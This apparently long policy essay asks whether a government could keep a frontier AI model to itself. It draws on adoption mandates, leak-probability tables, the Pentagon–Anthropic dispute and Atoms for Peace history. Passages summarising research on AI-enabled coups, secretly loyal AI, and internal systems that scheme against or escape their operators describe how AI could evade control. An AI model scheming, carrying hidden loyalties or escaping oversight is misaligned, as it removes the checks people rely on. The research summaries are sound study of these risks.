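At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI switched ChatGPT off there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the coding output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while Italians turned to tools for bypassing internet blocks. Those tools worked because ChatGPT was still running elsewhere. If a state kept the only copy of a model on its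 own machines, people would have no such workaround and would probably complain more.

A company can give way quickly to a small group of users. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and took an older model, GPT-4o, off ChatGPT's menu. Users who liked GPT-4o's manner protested online, and within about a day Sam Altman promised paying subscribers that they could have it back. OpenAI retired it in February 2026 despite renewed protests, when by its own figures only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. These users wanted a familiar product more than an unusual ability, so the case is better evidence of how people react to losing a model than of how they react to being denied a new one.

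The June shutdown seems to have provoked much less reaction from ordinary users, probably because few of them had come to rely on Fable in three days.

### The midterm campaign

AI became a real election issue in November 2026 and mostly helped candidates who promised to restrain the industry. Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. CBS News exit polls found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not their most important issue (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

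Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) counted 41 ballot measures limiting data centres, of which voters approved 40. In its August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centres most often cited the environment (28%), followed by quality of life (15%). Only 13% mentioned distrust of AI or the industry, and 10% mentioned utility bills. Voters were therefore deciding mainly about buildings near their homes, and a government can infer little from the results about whether they would tolerate a model the state keeps to itself.

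The industry's election spending achieved less than it had hoped. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the vote, and the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of them. (A super PAC is a political fund that can spend without limit if it does not coordinate with a candidate.) Leading the Future, the main network against strict AI rules, had 41 winners among its 48 candidates, but many of those winners had safe seats. Its best-known success came in June, in a Democratic primary in New York, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had designed the state's AI law. Bores lost even though Public First, a rival network that favours stricter rules and is backed by Anthropic, spent $15 million for him.

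Officials who wanted to withhold a model could cite this mood as some justification. But voters aimed most of their anger at companies and billionaires, and a government project would remove that target. People who resent Silicon Valley might well regard a model built with their taxes as theirs, and ask why they cannot use it.

### The cost of delay

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives an optimistic account of what voters would miss without access to frontier AI. He expected that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. The gains he listed included preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. He also described economic growth of 20% a year in poor countries as a dream worth aiming at.

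Amodei predicted that AI would speed up medical progress tenfold rather than make it instant, because cells grow at their own speed and experiments have to run in sequence. He expected more effective drugs to shorten clinical trials, which run long mainly when a drug barely works. On that view, each year of delay at the start loses several years' worth of ordinary medical progress. He still called for slower development in 2026, so he evidently does not think this loss is decisive.

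The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI catastrophe, later compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, namely ageing and ordinary disease. His calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counted only people now alive. It assumed that a successful superintelligence would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy young adult, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

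Someone with 40 years left would then gain on average from superintelligence so long as

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

where p is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any p below about 97%. This does not mean that people should accept such a risk today, because waiting might lower it. Bostrom's models therefore also asked how long to wait, and a simplified version of that problem uses the same assumptions. Let m be the chance that a person dies of something else during a one-year wait, and p′ the risk of catastrophe after it. Waiting a year pays for that person if

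(1 − m)(1 − p′) > 1 − p.

If the risk now stands at 20%, the answer differs sharply from one person to another.

| Person | Chance of dying during the year (m) | Fall in catastrophe risk that makes the wait worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| World average | About 0.75% | More than 0.6 points |
| Someone of about 80 | About 5% | More than 4.2 points |
| Patient with an illness that kills half within a year | 50% | No fall is enough |

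A one-year hold benefits the average person if researchers use it to reduce the danger even slightly, but it cannot benefit a dying patient, however much safer the AI becomes. For many settings of his model, Bostrom concluded that it was best to move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment, partly because researchers can learn more about safety once they have the real system to study. He warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His conclusion supports a government that holds a finished AI for months while people work on it, but not one that simply locks it away.

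The result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 33%. Counting future generations could change the answer much more, because they would also lose their lives in a catastrophe but would lose little from a delay. The calculation also applies to superintelligence, and a government that held back a model because of its hacking skill would risk less whether it released the model or kept it.

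Opponents of release can also argue that patients don't need the model to be released. Trusted scientists could use it inside a secure facility and publish the drug without the weights, and specialised systems that predict the shapes of proteins already help drug research without being able to carry out cyberattacks. This argument is strong when the dangerous ability has nothing to do with medicine, but weak in biology, where much of what helps a researcher disarm a virus may help someone else build one. A secure facility also has a limited number of places, so the officials who allocate them would be choosing which diseases get attention first.

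The danger also falls on the patients and their families. Bostrom's inequality already includes the risk to the person making the calculation, but a patient with a year to live may accept a risk that his healthy neighbours would refuse, and the neighbours would bear it too. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, told voters, "AI could potentially cure cancer, but it could also destroy our kids."

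### Why a majority for caution can lose

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often lose to small ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that withholding a model is worth $10 billion in avoided harm to 250 million adults, or $40 each, and that releasing it is worth $1 billion to ten firms, or $100 million each. If a lobbying campaign costs $5 million, any one of the firms would gain by paying for it alone, but no citizen would. Each citizen can also hope that others will do the work, so the citizens may not organise even though they have ten times as much at stake.

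Olson's reasoning applies to patients a little differently. They may number in the millions, but each has an enormous stake, and many already belong to an association with an office and a mailing list. AIPI found that 68% of voters wanted a review of advanced AI similar to the review of new drugs, against 20% who preferred lighter oversight. Americans have had such a review for drugs for decades, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) loosened it under pressure from patients waiting for treatment. In October 1988 AIDS activists besieged the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments. By the end of 1992 it had opened a route for patients to take some unapproved AIDS drugs outside trials, and had begun approving drugs for serious illnesses on indirect evidence of benefit. The activists did not need to turn the public against drug safety, because they were asking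 the agency to change its rules only for a particular group.

The larger group can win when the danger it faces becomes vivid. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to tighten drug regulation was struggling in 1962 until Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative on sale in Europe, had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies. Congress passed a strengthened version within months. Opponents of a data centre have a complaint as concrete as any lobby's, because it brings noise and higher bills to their town, and a ballot measure lets them decide without first organising a campaign in Washington. Rich donors can also fund campaigns that individual citizens will not, as they did through Public First, whose $63 million exceeded the at least $54 million that NDTV Profit reported for Leading the Future.

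It also matters which side needs a government decision to get what it wants. The AI industry could lose elections in 2026 and still hope to stop regulation, because a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out. A state-held model would be secret from the start, so the people who wanted it released would be the ones who needed a decision. However, they might need only a signature from the president or a cabinet secretary, and they could ask each new one.

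Drug officials also have a reason to refuse approval because the victims of a harmful drug can be named, while the people who died waiting for a good one are hard to identify. Officials withholding an AI would at first be even safer from blame, because nobody could say which drug the model would have found. They would lose this protection once the model, or a foreign rival, had helped find a treatment that worked. Patients with other diseases could then cite that treatment and ask for the same help. If the government had announced the discovery to justify its spending, that announcement would be their best argument.

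## Government agencies as users: adoption mandates and the spread of a withheld model

Unlike patients, voters and firms, agencies would request a withheld model from inside the government, and a government that had paid for a frontier model would almost certainly let some of them use it. American agencies could also cite standing orders from the White House and the Pentagon, which since 2025 have told them to adopt frontier AI quickly and widely. Officials wrote those orders with commercial models in mind, but the accounts, contracts and habits that followed would also help spread a state-held model.

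### The orders to adopt AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending, issued two memoranda in April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for a widening gap in adoption. M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), required each agency to write an AI strategy, appoint a chief AI officer and manage the risks of high-impact uses. Agencies had 60 to 365 days for the various tasks, including 270 days to write a policy on generative AI (Bob Gourley's summary for businesses). They can waive the rules on high-impact uses if they can justify it, according to the National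 Law Review.

In July 2025 the U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a mandate that agencies provide AI tools and training, as far as they could, to "all employees whose work could benefit from access to frontier language models". Because these models are general-purpose, that covers nearly all office staff. The plan also asked the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, to set up a toolbox from which any agency could choose among several models, and a programme to transfer advanced AI capabilities quickly between agencies. It called for the Defense Department to switch tasks to AI permanently once it had automated them successfully.

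The Pentagon's own strategy is more urgent. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now also calls the Defense Department, set out to give its three million civilian and military personnel leading American models "at all classification levels". It wants new models to reach them within 30 days of public release, and it made a vendor's ability to meet that schedule a primary criterion for buying. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the strategy memo that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how closely a model's behavior matches what its makers intend).

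The strategy's 30-day deadline starts at public release, so it does not strictly require anyone to share a model that is never released. But the strategy also states that the department cannot work with models that are months or years old. A general who knew that another part of the government held a better model could cite that line to ask for access.

### Users and prices in late 2026

In August 2025, GSA opened USAi, a website where agencies could try several companies' models for free. Since 1 September 2026, agencies have paid a platform fee plus the cost of their own usage, according to FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said in MeriTalk's *GSA Begins Charging Agencies for USAi* that the free trial had helped show whether agencies were getting a return from the platform. GSA now presents the fee as payment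 for handling procurement and testing for agencies, according to Bracken's October article, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026). Charging gives agencies a reason to drop what they do not use, so it probably limits the spread of ordinary models more than any safety rule does.

GSA also negotiates discounts under the OneGov programme. OpenAI had offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency, and in September it agreed a new deal with GSA that halves the usage price until the end of 2028. According to OpenAI figures reported by Will (2026) in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, over 1 million government employees already had access, and the new deal extends it to about 23 million people in federal, state, local and tribal government. The deal includes GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, and some access to Daybreak, its cybersecurity platform.

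The Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, grew fastest. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, counted 80,000 AI users in December 2025, when the platform opened with Google's Gemini, and 1.5 million the following June, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported that the platform reached its first million users within two months of opening. On 31 August the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok for sensitive but unclassified work and announced 1.7 million users to date, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. Less than four weeks later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure higher than that running total. The new chatbots may have attracted many new users, or the department may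 count users differently in different announcements. Its strategy makes usage one of the main criteria for funding AI systems, so managers have a reason to report high numbers.

The figures show how quickly a new model could reach people once officials agreed to add it, since the accounts already exist. They cover only commercial products, so they do not show how far a withheld model would spread. The department's leaders have an interest in moving quickly. Graham quoted its top AI officer, who answered calls for slower AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

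### From one agency to the rest of the country

Suppose a government project finished a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and gave it first to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. The military's Cyber Command would want it next, as would the Department of Homeland Security, which helps protect civilian networks, and the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Each would have a good case, and whoever refused would have to explain why another agency's networks mattered less. Joint work also spreads tools. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an AI agent (a model that carries out a series of steps by itself) that an Army team built with FBI and Coast Guard staff for the White House's World Cup task force.

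Contractors would get access at about the same time, because they run much of the government's computing and write much of its software. The Department of War already lists them among GenAI.mil's users, along with soldiers and civilian staff. A contractor's engineers may work for the Air Force one year and a bank the next. Even if the government forbids the firm to use the model for the bank, the engineers can still use what they learned from it.

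State governments and grantees also have strong claims to access. States run elections, prisons and public hospitals, and hackers attack them constantly. Universities do a lot of federally funded research, and the Action Plan wanted to give researchers more access to first-rate private models through a national programme of shared computing. Once these users have general access, a model can no longer reasonably be called withheld. Until then, officials can choose users by what their work requires, and can discipline or prosecute them under federal rules. The ChatGPT deal covers 23 million people, who qualify because they have a public employer, as about one in seven American workers do. Offering a model on those terms is close to releasing it publicly, even if the government checks employment and could still close any account.

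A withheld model's hacking ability may be effectively released before the rest of the model. If contractors get the model and are allowed to use it on commercial work too, the ability that worried people is already on the market, though most of the public has never seen the model.

Some of what a withheld model produces leaves the government even when no outsider has access to the model. Staff publish reports and code that it wrote. Software companies ship patches for flaws it found, and a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. If staff use the model on unclassified systems, rivals may collect enough of its answers to distill a model of their own. Officials may also fail to notice when an answer reveals sensitive information. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the security supplier Broadcom, offered MeriTalk's readers a hypothetical case in which an AI reads properly protected maintenance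 schedules, supply data and deployment plans and works out which military units will soon be least ready to fight, a conclusion that no single document contains. Lee has a commercial interest in security concerns, but the problem he described is real, and a stronger model would make it worse.

Agency use also spreads the expectation of access. The Army team's leader, Captain Ryan Hetrick, said one agent cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and that he relies on trained enthusiasts to carry such tools to other units. A unit that has reorganised around the shorter time will resist going back. People who leave for private firms will know what the tools can do and may ask why their new employer cannot have them.

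### The chance of a leak

Let p be the chance that one user leaks something important about a model, or misuses it, in the course of a year. If users act independently, the chance that all N of them behave is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Users (N) | At least one case if p is 1 in 100,000 | Expected cases at that p | At least one case if p is 1 in 11 million |
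|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 | 0.9% |
| 1 million | Nearly 100% | 10 | 9% |
| 3 million | Nearly 100% | 30 | 24% |

The value of 1 in 100,000 is only an illustration. The lower value is a rough estimate from famous leaks of American secrets. At least five people were responsible for such leaks between 2010 and 2023: Chelsea Manning, Joshua Schulte, Jack Teixeira, and two employees of contractors, Edward Snowden and Reality Winner. Around four million people held security clearances in a typical year, so the rate was about one in 11 million per person per year. This is too low for most purposes because it leaves out spies who never published anything and all lesser kinds of misuse. Even at this rate, giving the Pentagon's entire workforce access would carry about a one in four chance each year of a leak on that scale.

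The formula assumes that users' failures are independent, but one flaw in the platform, or one trick for bypassing its safeguards that staff share on a message board, can affect everyone at once. If such a failure has a 2% chance of happening each year, on top of the individual risk of 1 in 100,000, the total risk with 1,000 users rises from 1% to about 3%. Cutting the number of users to ten would still leave about 2%. The formula also treats one case the same as ten thousand, and a clerk who uses the model for his son's homework the same as a stolen copy.

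Officials choose the first users carefully, so the average p probably rises as the number of users grows. Foreign intelligence services will focus on the users with the most valuable access, and an administrator who can copy the weights may matter more than a million people who can only query the model.

Hosted access, which lets agencies use the model without holding its weights, is the most valuable protection against leaks by users. If someone leaks a password or a batch of answers, the government can replace or close off what was exposed, and the weights stay where they were. Logging helps investigators trace leaks and deters some people from trying, but nobody can read the logs of two million users, so other software would have to do most of the checking. Serving every classification level makes it hard to host the model in one place, because secret and top-secret networks are cut off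 from the ordinary internet. Each would probably need its own copy of the weights, with its own administrators.

Compartments limit each group of users to the abilities it needs, which reduces the most important risk, a leak or misuse involving the dangerous abilities. If only 1,000 of a million employees have the full model and the rest have a restricted version, the chance of such a leak or misuse falls back to about 1% in the illustration. But somebody has to keep refusing the other 999,000, many of whom do work that could benefit from the full model.

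### The order to stop using Claude

The Pentagon wanted AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", a phrase the January strategy had told officials to insert. Anthropic asked for two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" all use of the company's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out, according to Harris and Cho's brief for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it.

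GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and from its list of approved suppliers. On 26 March, after 27 days, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's directive and one of the Pentagon's two designations, and GSA put the company back on both. An order can evidently remove a model from a shared platform quickly, and a court ruling can reverse that just as fast. The directive was blocked too soon to show whether civilian agencies would have kept obeying it once they missed the tools.

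In April Anthropic showed Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, to selected partners. Within days the White House was discussing its use in federal agencies, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Three days after that report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was already using the model. It added that the military was broadening its use of Anthropic's tools while telling a court that those tools endangered national security. Reuters could not verify the account, and neither the agency nor the department had replied to its questions (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

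If the report is right, adopting the model was not quite disobedience, because the court had already blocked the president's directive and the Pentagon's phase-out period had four months left. Still, taking on a new model fits poorly with phasing out its supplier. A federal appeals court upheld the second designation on 25 September, so the department may still remove Anthropic's products from its own systems. Harris and Cho also reported that some defence contractors had stopped using Claude after the February announcement, while others waited to see how the dispute ended.

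Agencies probably found it easier to comply with the ban for everyday work than for hacking and network defence, because several companies sell a good office assistant. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified networks. None of these companies offered a model that matched Mythos at finding software flaws, and the ban appears to have broken down for that work. A state-held frontier AI would always present the same problem, since it would be worth holding only if nothing else matched it. The exemption also seems to have come through the White House, which had issued the order. The officials who could order agencies not to use a model also answer for those agencies' results.

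The comparison is imperfect because Washington was punishing a supplier, and few officials can have believed that Claude was dangerous to use. They might follow an order more faithfully if they thought the model could escape its operators or help terrorists. The case of Mythos gives little reason to expect this, though, because the NSA would want it for the same ability that made people fear it, which was breaking into computers.

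### When only the government has the model

Some researchers reverse the safety argument and treat exclusive government access as a danger itself. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could make it easier for a small group to seize power illegally. Today such an attempt needs soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to keep offices running, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI can do their work, the plotters need far fewer people. The report describes three ways this could happen. Leaders might deploy AI that is openly loyal to them, somebody might build in a secret loyalty, or a small group might have sole access to abilities such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning.

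A state that withheld its model from everyone else would be choosing sole access as a policy, and would remove an outside check that existed in February. Anthropic's two conditions became public because a company was able to refuse. If the government owned the weights, only its own employees would be in a position to object to how the model was used.

Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and colleagues (2025) focused mainly on companies in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. They argued that AI companies could run their best systems internally for long periods while outsiders knew little about it. If those systems did AI research, progress could speed up and escape the company's control before anybody outside noticed, or the company could quietly gather great economic and political power. The same could happen in a government project,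 where classification hides more than commercial secrecy does. Their suggested remedies include rules on who may use an internal system and for what, monitoring for models that scheme against their operators, an oversight board, and disclosure to selected outsiders.

Defenders of withholding can reply that nuclear arsenals, which governments also hold alone, have not led to coups in the democracies that own them. But nuclear weapons are of little use for taking over one's own ministries, and maintaining and launching them takes many people. The coup argument depends on AI replacing people throughout a government, which no present system could do. How much it should worry anyone depends on how soon one expects such systems.

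A better reply is that public release would hand the same abilities to every other would-be plotter, along with criminals and hostile states. Davidson and his co-authors instead recommended sharing powerful capabilities among several independent parties, so that no small group had them alone, and writing rules for legitimate use that apply to heads of government too. Leaving frontier AI to one company would also concentrate power, and competing suppliers are an obvious safeguard that a sole government project would lack. The Pentagon cited the need to avoid dependence on a single vendor when it added Grok to GenAI.mil.

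Sharing the full model with a small group of overseers appears to add little risk. Suppose 1,000 people outside the executive's chain of command had access, such as congressional staff with technical training, court-appointed experts and independent testers. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of leaking or misusing the model, they would add about one percentage point a year to the chance of a leak or misuse. At the same rate, giving it to a million federal employees would make at least one case nearly certain. It would also do much less to prevent an abuse of power, because they all work for the same president, who could have their accounts closed. The adoption orders are expanding access among federal employees. Overseers outside the executive have no comparable order to cite, so to get access they would have to persuade the officials they want to monitor.

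## Atoms for Peace: how the United States opened its nuclear monopoly

From 1946 to 1954 the US government held atomic energy much as some people now want a government to hold frontier AI. It had built the technology itself and feared what others would do with it. No American firm could own a power reactor, and foreign governments could not get the know-how to build one. By the end of 1957 private companies were building reactors at home, and American officials were helping dozens of countries start their own nuclear programmes. The government has kept its bomb designs secret to this day.

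### The law of 1946

A reactor splits uranium atoms in a controlled way, releasing heat that can drive a generator. It also turns some of the uranium into plutonium, and a few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb. The other route to a bomb is enrichment, which concentrates uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the U.S. government control of both routes. A new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), became the sole owner of every plant for making bomb material, except research facilities too small to produce a bomb's worth in a reasonable time. It also owned all the material, including any that a private laboratory had lawfully made. Since any large reactor makes plutonium, no electricity company could own one. Restricted data covered power production as well as bombs, and anyone who passed it on with intent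 to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

Even this law allowed some release. The AEC could lend material to researchers and doctors, in amounts too small for a weapon, and had to recall it from anyone who broke the safety rules. It could also distribute radioactive isotopes, which hospitals use in diagnosis and treatment. Hospitals got these without the reactors, much as patients might get a drug that a withheld AI had helped to find. Once an industrial use became practical, the AEC had to report on it to the president, who passed the report to Congress. The AEC could issue licences ninety days later.

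The rules for other countries were stricter. The AEC could not exchange information about industrial uses with any of them until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. This cut off even Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet bomb

American officials did try to create such safeguards. The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, divided nuclear work into "safe" and "dangerous" activities. An international authority would own the dangerous ones, such as mining uranium, enriching it and making plutonium. Nations could do the safe ones themselves, such as using isotopes and running small research reactors. The committee hoped power reactors could also be made safe by adding isotopes to their fuel that made it unsuitable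 for bombs, but scientists soon warned that this was less reliable than it seemed.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties that no great power could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed first. A UN commission endorsed the plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) called the plan revolutionary. Baruch's terms would have stopped the Soviet bomb programme while the American arsenal still existed, so Stalin had little reason to accept them.

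In early September 1949 a US Air Force unit detected radioactive debris over the Pacific, and the US government learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The American monopoly had lasted four years. Epoch AI estimates that a lead over open AI models would last about four months.

Washington responded to the Soviet test by expanding its weapons program rather than opening up. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983), an official history, describes President Truman's decision to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb and a three-year, $3 billion expansion of the plants that made bomb material. The law that let companies own reactors came five years after the Soviet test. Losing the monopoly weakened the case for secrecy, but people still had to press for the change.

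### Who wanted the atom opened

The United States gave American companies access first. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, publicly encouraged a partnership with industry in 1947, and the AEC let a few industry committees behind its security barriers to look for commercial uses. In 1951 it invited in four teams that paired electricity companies with chemical or engineering firms. Their plans relied heavily on selling plutonium to the government as well as power to households. That December an experimental reactor in Idaho produced a little electricity. Buck wrote that by the end of 1952, interest in nuclear power was broad in both Congress and industry.

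The companies were less eager than this suggests. Coal was cheap in the United States, and nobody knew what a reactor accident would cost. Manufacturers held back until Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which provided up to $500 million of government cover per accident on top of private insurance. Private utilities also had a defensive motive, because many Democrats in Congress wanted the government to build nuclear power stations itself. A bill requiring this passed the Senate in 1956 but failed in the House. The utilities could do without the technology, but they built reactors partly to keep the government out of their market.

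The AEC had its own reasons to want a peaceful mission. Lilienthal had hoped to develop the civilian side, but weapons took most of the budget until 1966, when the two sides first received about equal shares. Lewis Strauss, a later chairman, promoted the peaceful atom around the world. But he resisted when Congress and the Eisenhower administration pressed him to develop a small power reactor for export, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inherited the AEC's licensing work. He feared that a reactor supplied to Spain might "blow up and kill thousands of people" because its operators had too little training. The AEC built its demonstration plant near Pittsburgh instead. An official who feared being blamed for a specific kind of accident could evidently hold back one product, at least while the United States exported research reactors instead.

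Foreign rivalry was probably the main reason for the change of policy. The NRC attributed the change to Soviet advances in nuclear weapons and to commercial competition from Britain and Canada. American manufacturers wanted to establish a world market while they still had a technical lead. Rivalry also shaped later decisions about whom to help. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that suppliers tended to help their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies tended to help other democracies. He found very little sign that worry about the spread of weapons guided suppliers.

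### From the speech to private fuel

President Eisenhower presented the new policy to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. *Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" Speech* (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for use in farming, medicine and electricity. The speech also had a propaganda purpose. *Total Cold War* (2006), by the historian Kenneth Osgood, describes the campaign that followed as an effort to make foreign publics more comfortable with a growing American arsenal, which rose from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

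Congress then rewrote the law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which called for a programme to spread the peaceful benefits of atomic energy to cooperating nations as widely as security allowed. The act also let companies own reactors under licence and see the technical data they needed to build them. But the government still owned all reactor fuel, so companies had to lease it.

In August 1955 more than 1,400 scientists from 73 nations met in Geneva for the first UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The Americans brought a small working reactor, which Switzerland bought afterwards. By then the AEC had declassified most of its literature on reactor technology. The papers at Geneva also covered ways of chemically separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, a step needed to make a plutonium bomb.

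The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in October 1957. Its first head was Sterling Cole, a former congressman who had co-sponsored the 1954 law. According to the Idaho National Laboratory, the uranium pool that Eisenhower had proposed was never created because the Soviet Union did not agree to it. The agency became known mainly for inspections.

| Date | Step | What others could now have | What the US government kept |
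|---|---|---|---|
| August 1946 | First Atomic Energy Act | Isotopes, and small loans of material for research and medicine | Large reactors, all fuel, industrial know-how |
| August 1954 | Second Atomic Energy Act | Reactors under licence, leased fuel, technical data, cooperation agreements for other countries | Ownership of fuel, enrichment plants, bomb designs |
| August 1955 | Geneva conference | Published reactor research, including plutonium chemistry | Ownership of fuel, enrichment plants, bomb designs |
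| October 1957 | IAEA opens | Reactors, fuel and experts through an international body | Ownership of fuel at home, enrichment plants, bomb designs |
| August 1964 | Private Ownership Act | Private ownership of reactor fuel | Enrichment plants, bomb designs |

The government gave up its nuclear monopoly in steps over eighteen years and could stop after any of them, so it never had to decide whether to release everything at once.

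### What the programme bought

The gifts cost the United States little. Under an offer of June 1955, it paid half the cost of a friendly country's research reactor, up to $350,000. By 1962 it had made grants for 26 reactors, which at that rate cost at most about $9 million. According to the NRC, the United States also made equipment grants to 19 other countries, and 33 nations had signed cooperation agreements with the AEC.

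Recipients had to accept conditions, including American safeguards, which meant inspections and accounting for nuclear material. In late 1960 these safeguards applied to 62 facilities in 23 countries, according to a report by the AEC and the State Department that James Lay forwarded to the National Security Council (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*). The Soviet Union had a smaller programme, and the two powers sometimes courted the same country. Yugoslavia got a research reactor from the Soviet Union and a $200,000 American grant towards another.

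Nuclear power itself spread more slowly. Washington and Euratom, the atomic energy community of six western European countries, had planned a million kilowatts of American-designed reactors by 1963, but by early 1961 they had only one proposal. American companies later outsold foreign competitors by two to one, partly because the government subsidised the enriched fuel their designs needed. Officials thought this also helped security, since countries that depended on American fuel had to accept inspections.

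The influence the United States gained from these gifts did not last. By the early 1970s, the NRC wrote, allies had become competitors in the reactor market. The United States had declassified nearly all its information on peaceful uses, and American officials were surprised when allies refused to share theirs or asked for payment. A state that releases a technology to gain influence has less to bargain with afterwards.

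### Plutonium for India

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States agreed to supply 21 tons of heavy water for it. Heavy water slows the particles that split uranium atoms, which lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier had the right to inspect. CIRUS started up in 1960.

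A reactor of this type makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt of heat per day. CIRUS had a capacity of 40 megawatts. If it ran 65% of the time, its yearly output would be

0.9 × 40 × 365 × 0.65 ≈ 8,500 grams,

or 8.5 kilograms. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms. A reactor of one megawatt, closer in size to many that Washington helped pay for, would take about 28 years to make that much on the same assumptions. Many of the American-backed reactors also used enriched fuel, which makes less plutonium. "Research reactor" was therefore a poor guide to danger, and the size and fuel mattered far more.

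India built a plant to separate the plutonium, using methods other countries had published. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a peaceful explosion and denied breaking its promise.

There had been earlier signs of trouble. Lay's memorandum reported that India had led a 1960 resolution that would have gutted the IAEA's proposed inspections, and mentioned reports that Moscow would offer India a large power reactor with "no strings attached". India eventually bought its first power station from an American company and accepted inspections there, but a buyer with several possible suppliers can bargain over the conditions.

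The rules tightened after 1974. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began to agree on common conditions for their exports. Since 1978, American law has generally required customer countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026), exports of reactors, their critical parts or their fuel still need a framework agreement that Congress has reviewed. These changes could not recover the plutonium India already had.

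### Did civilian aid spread the bomb?

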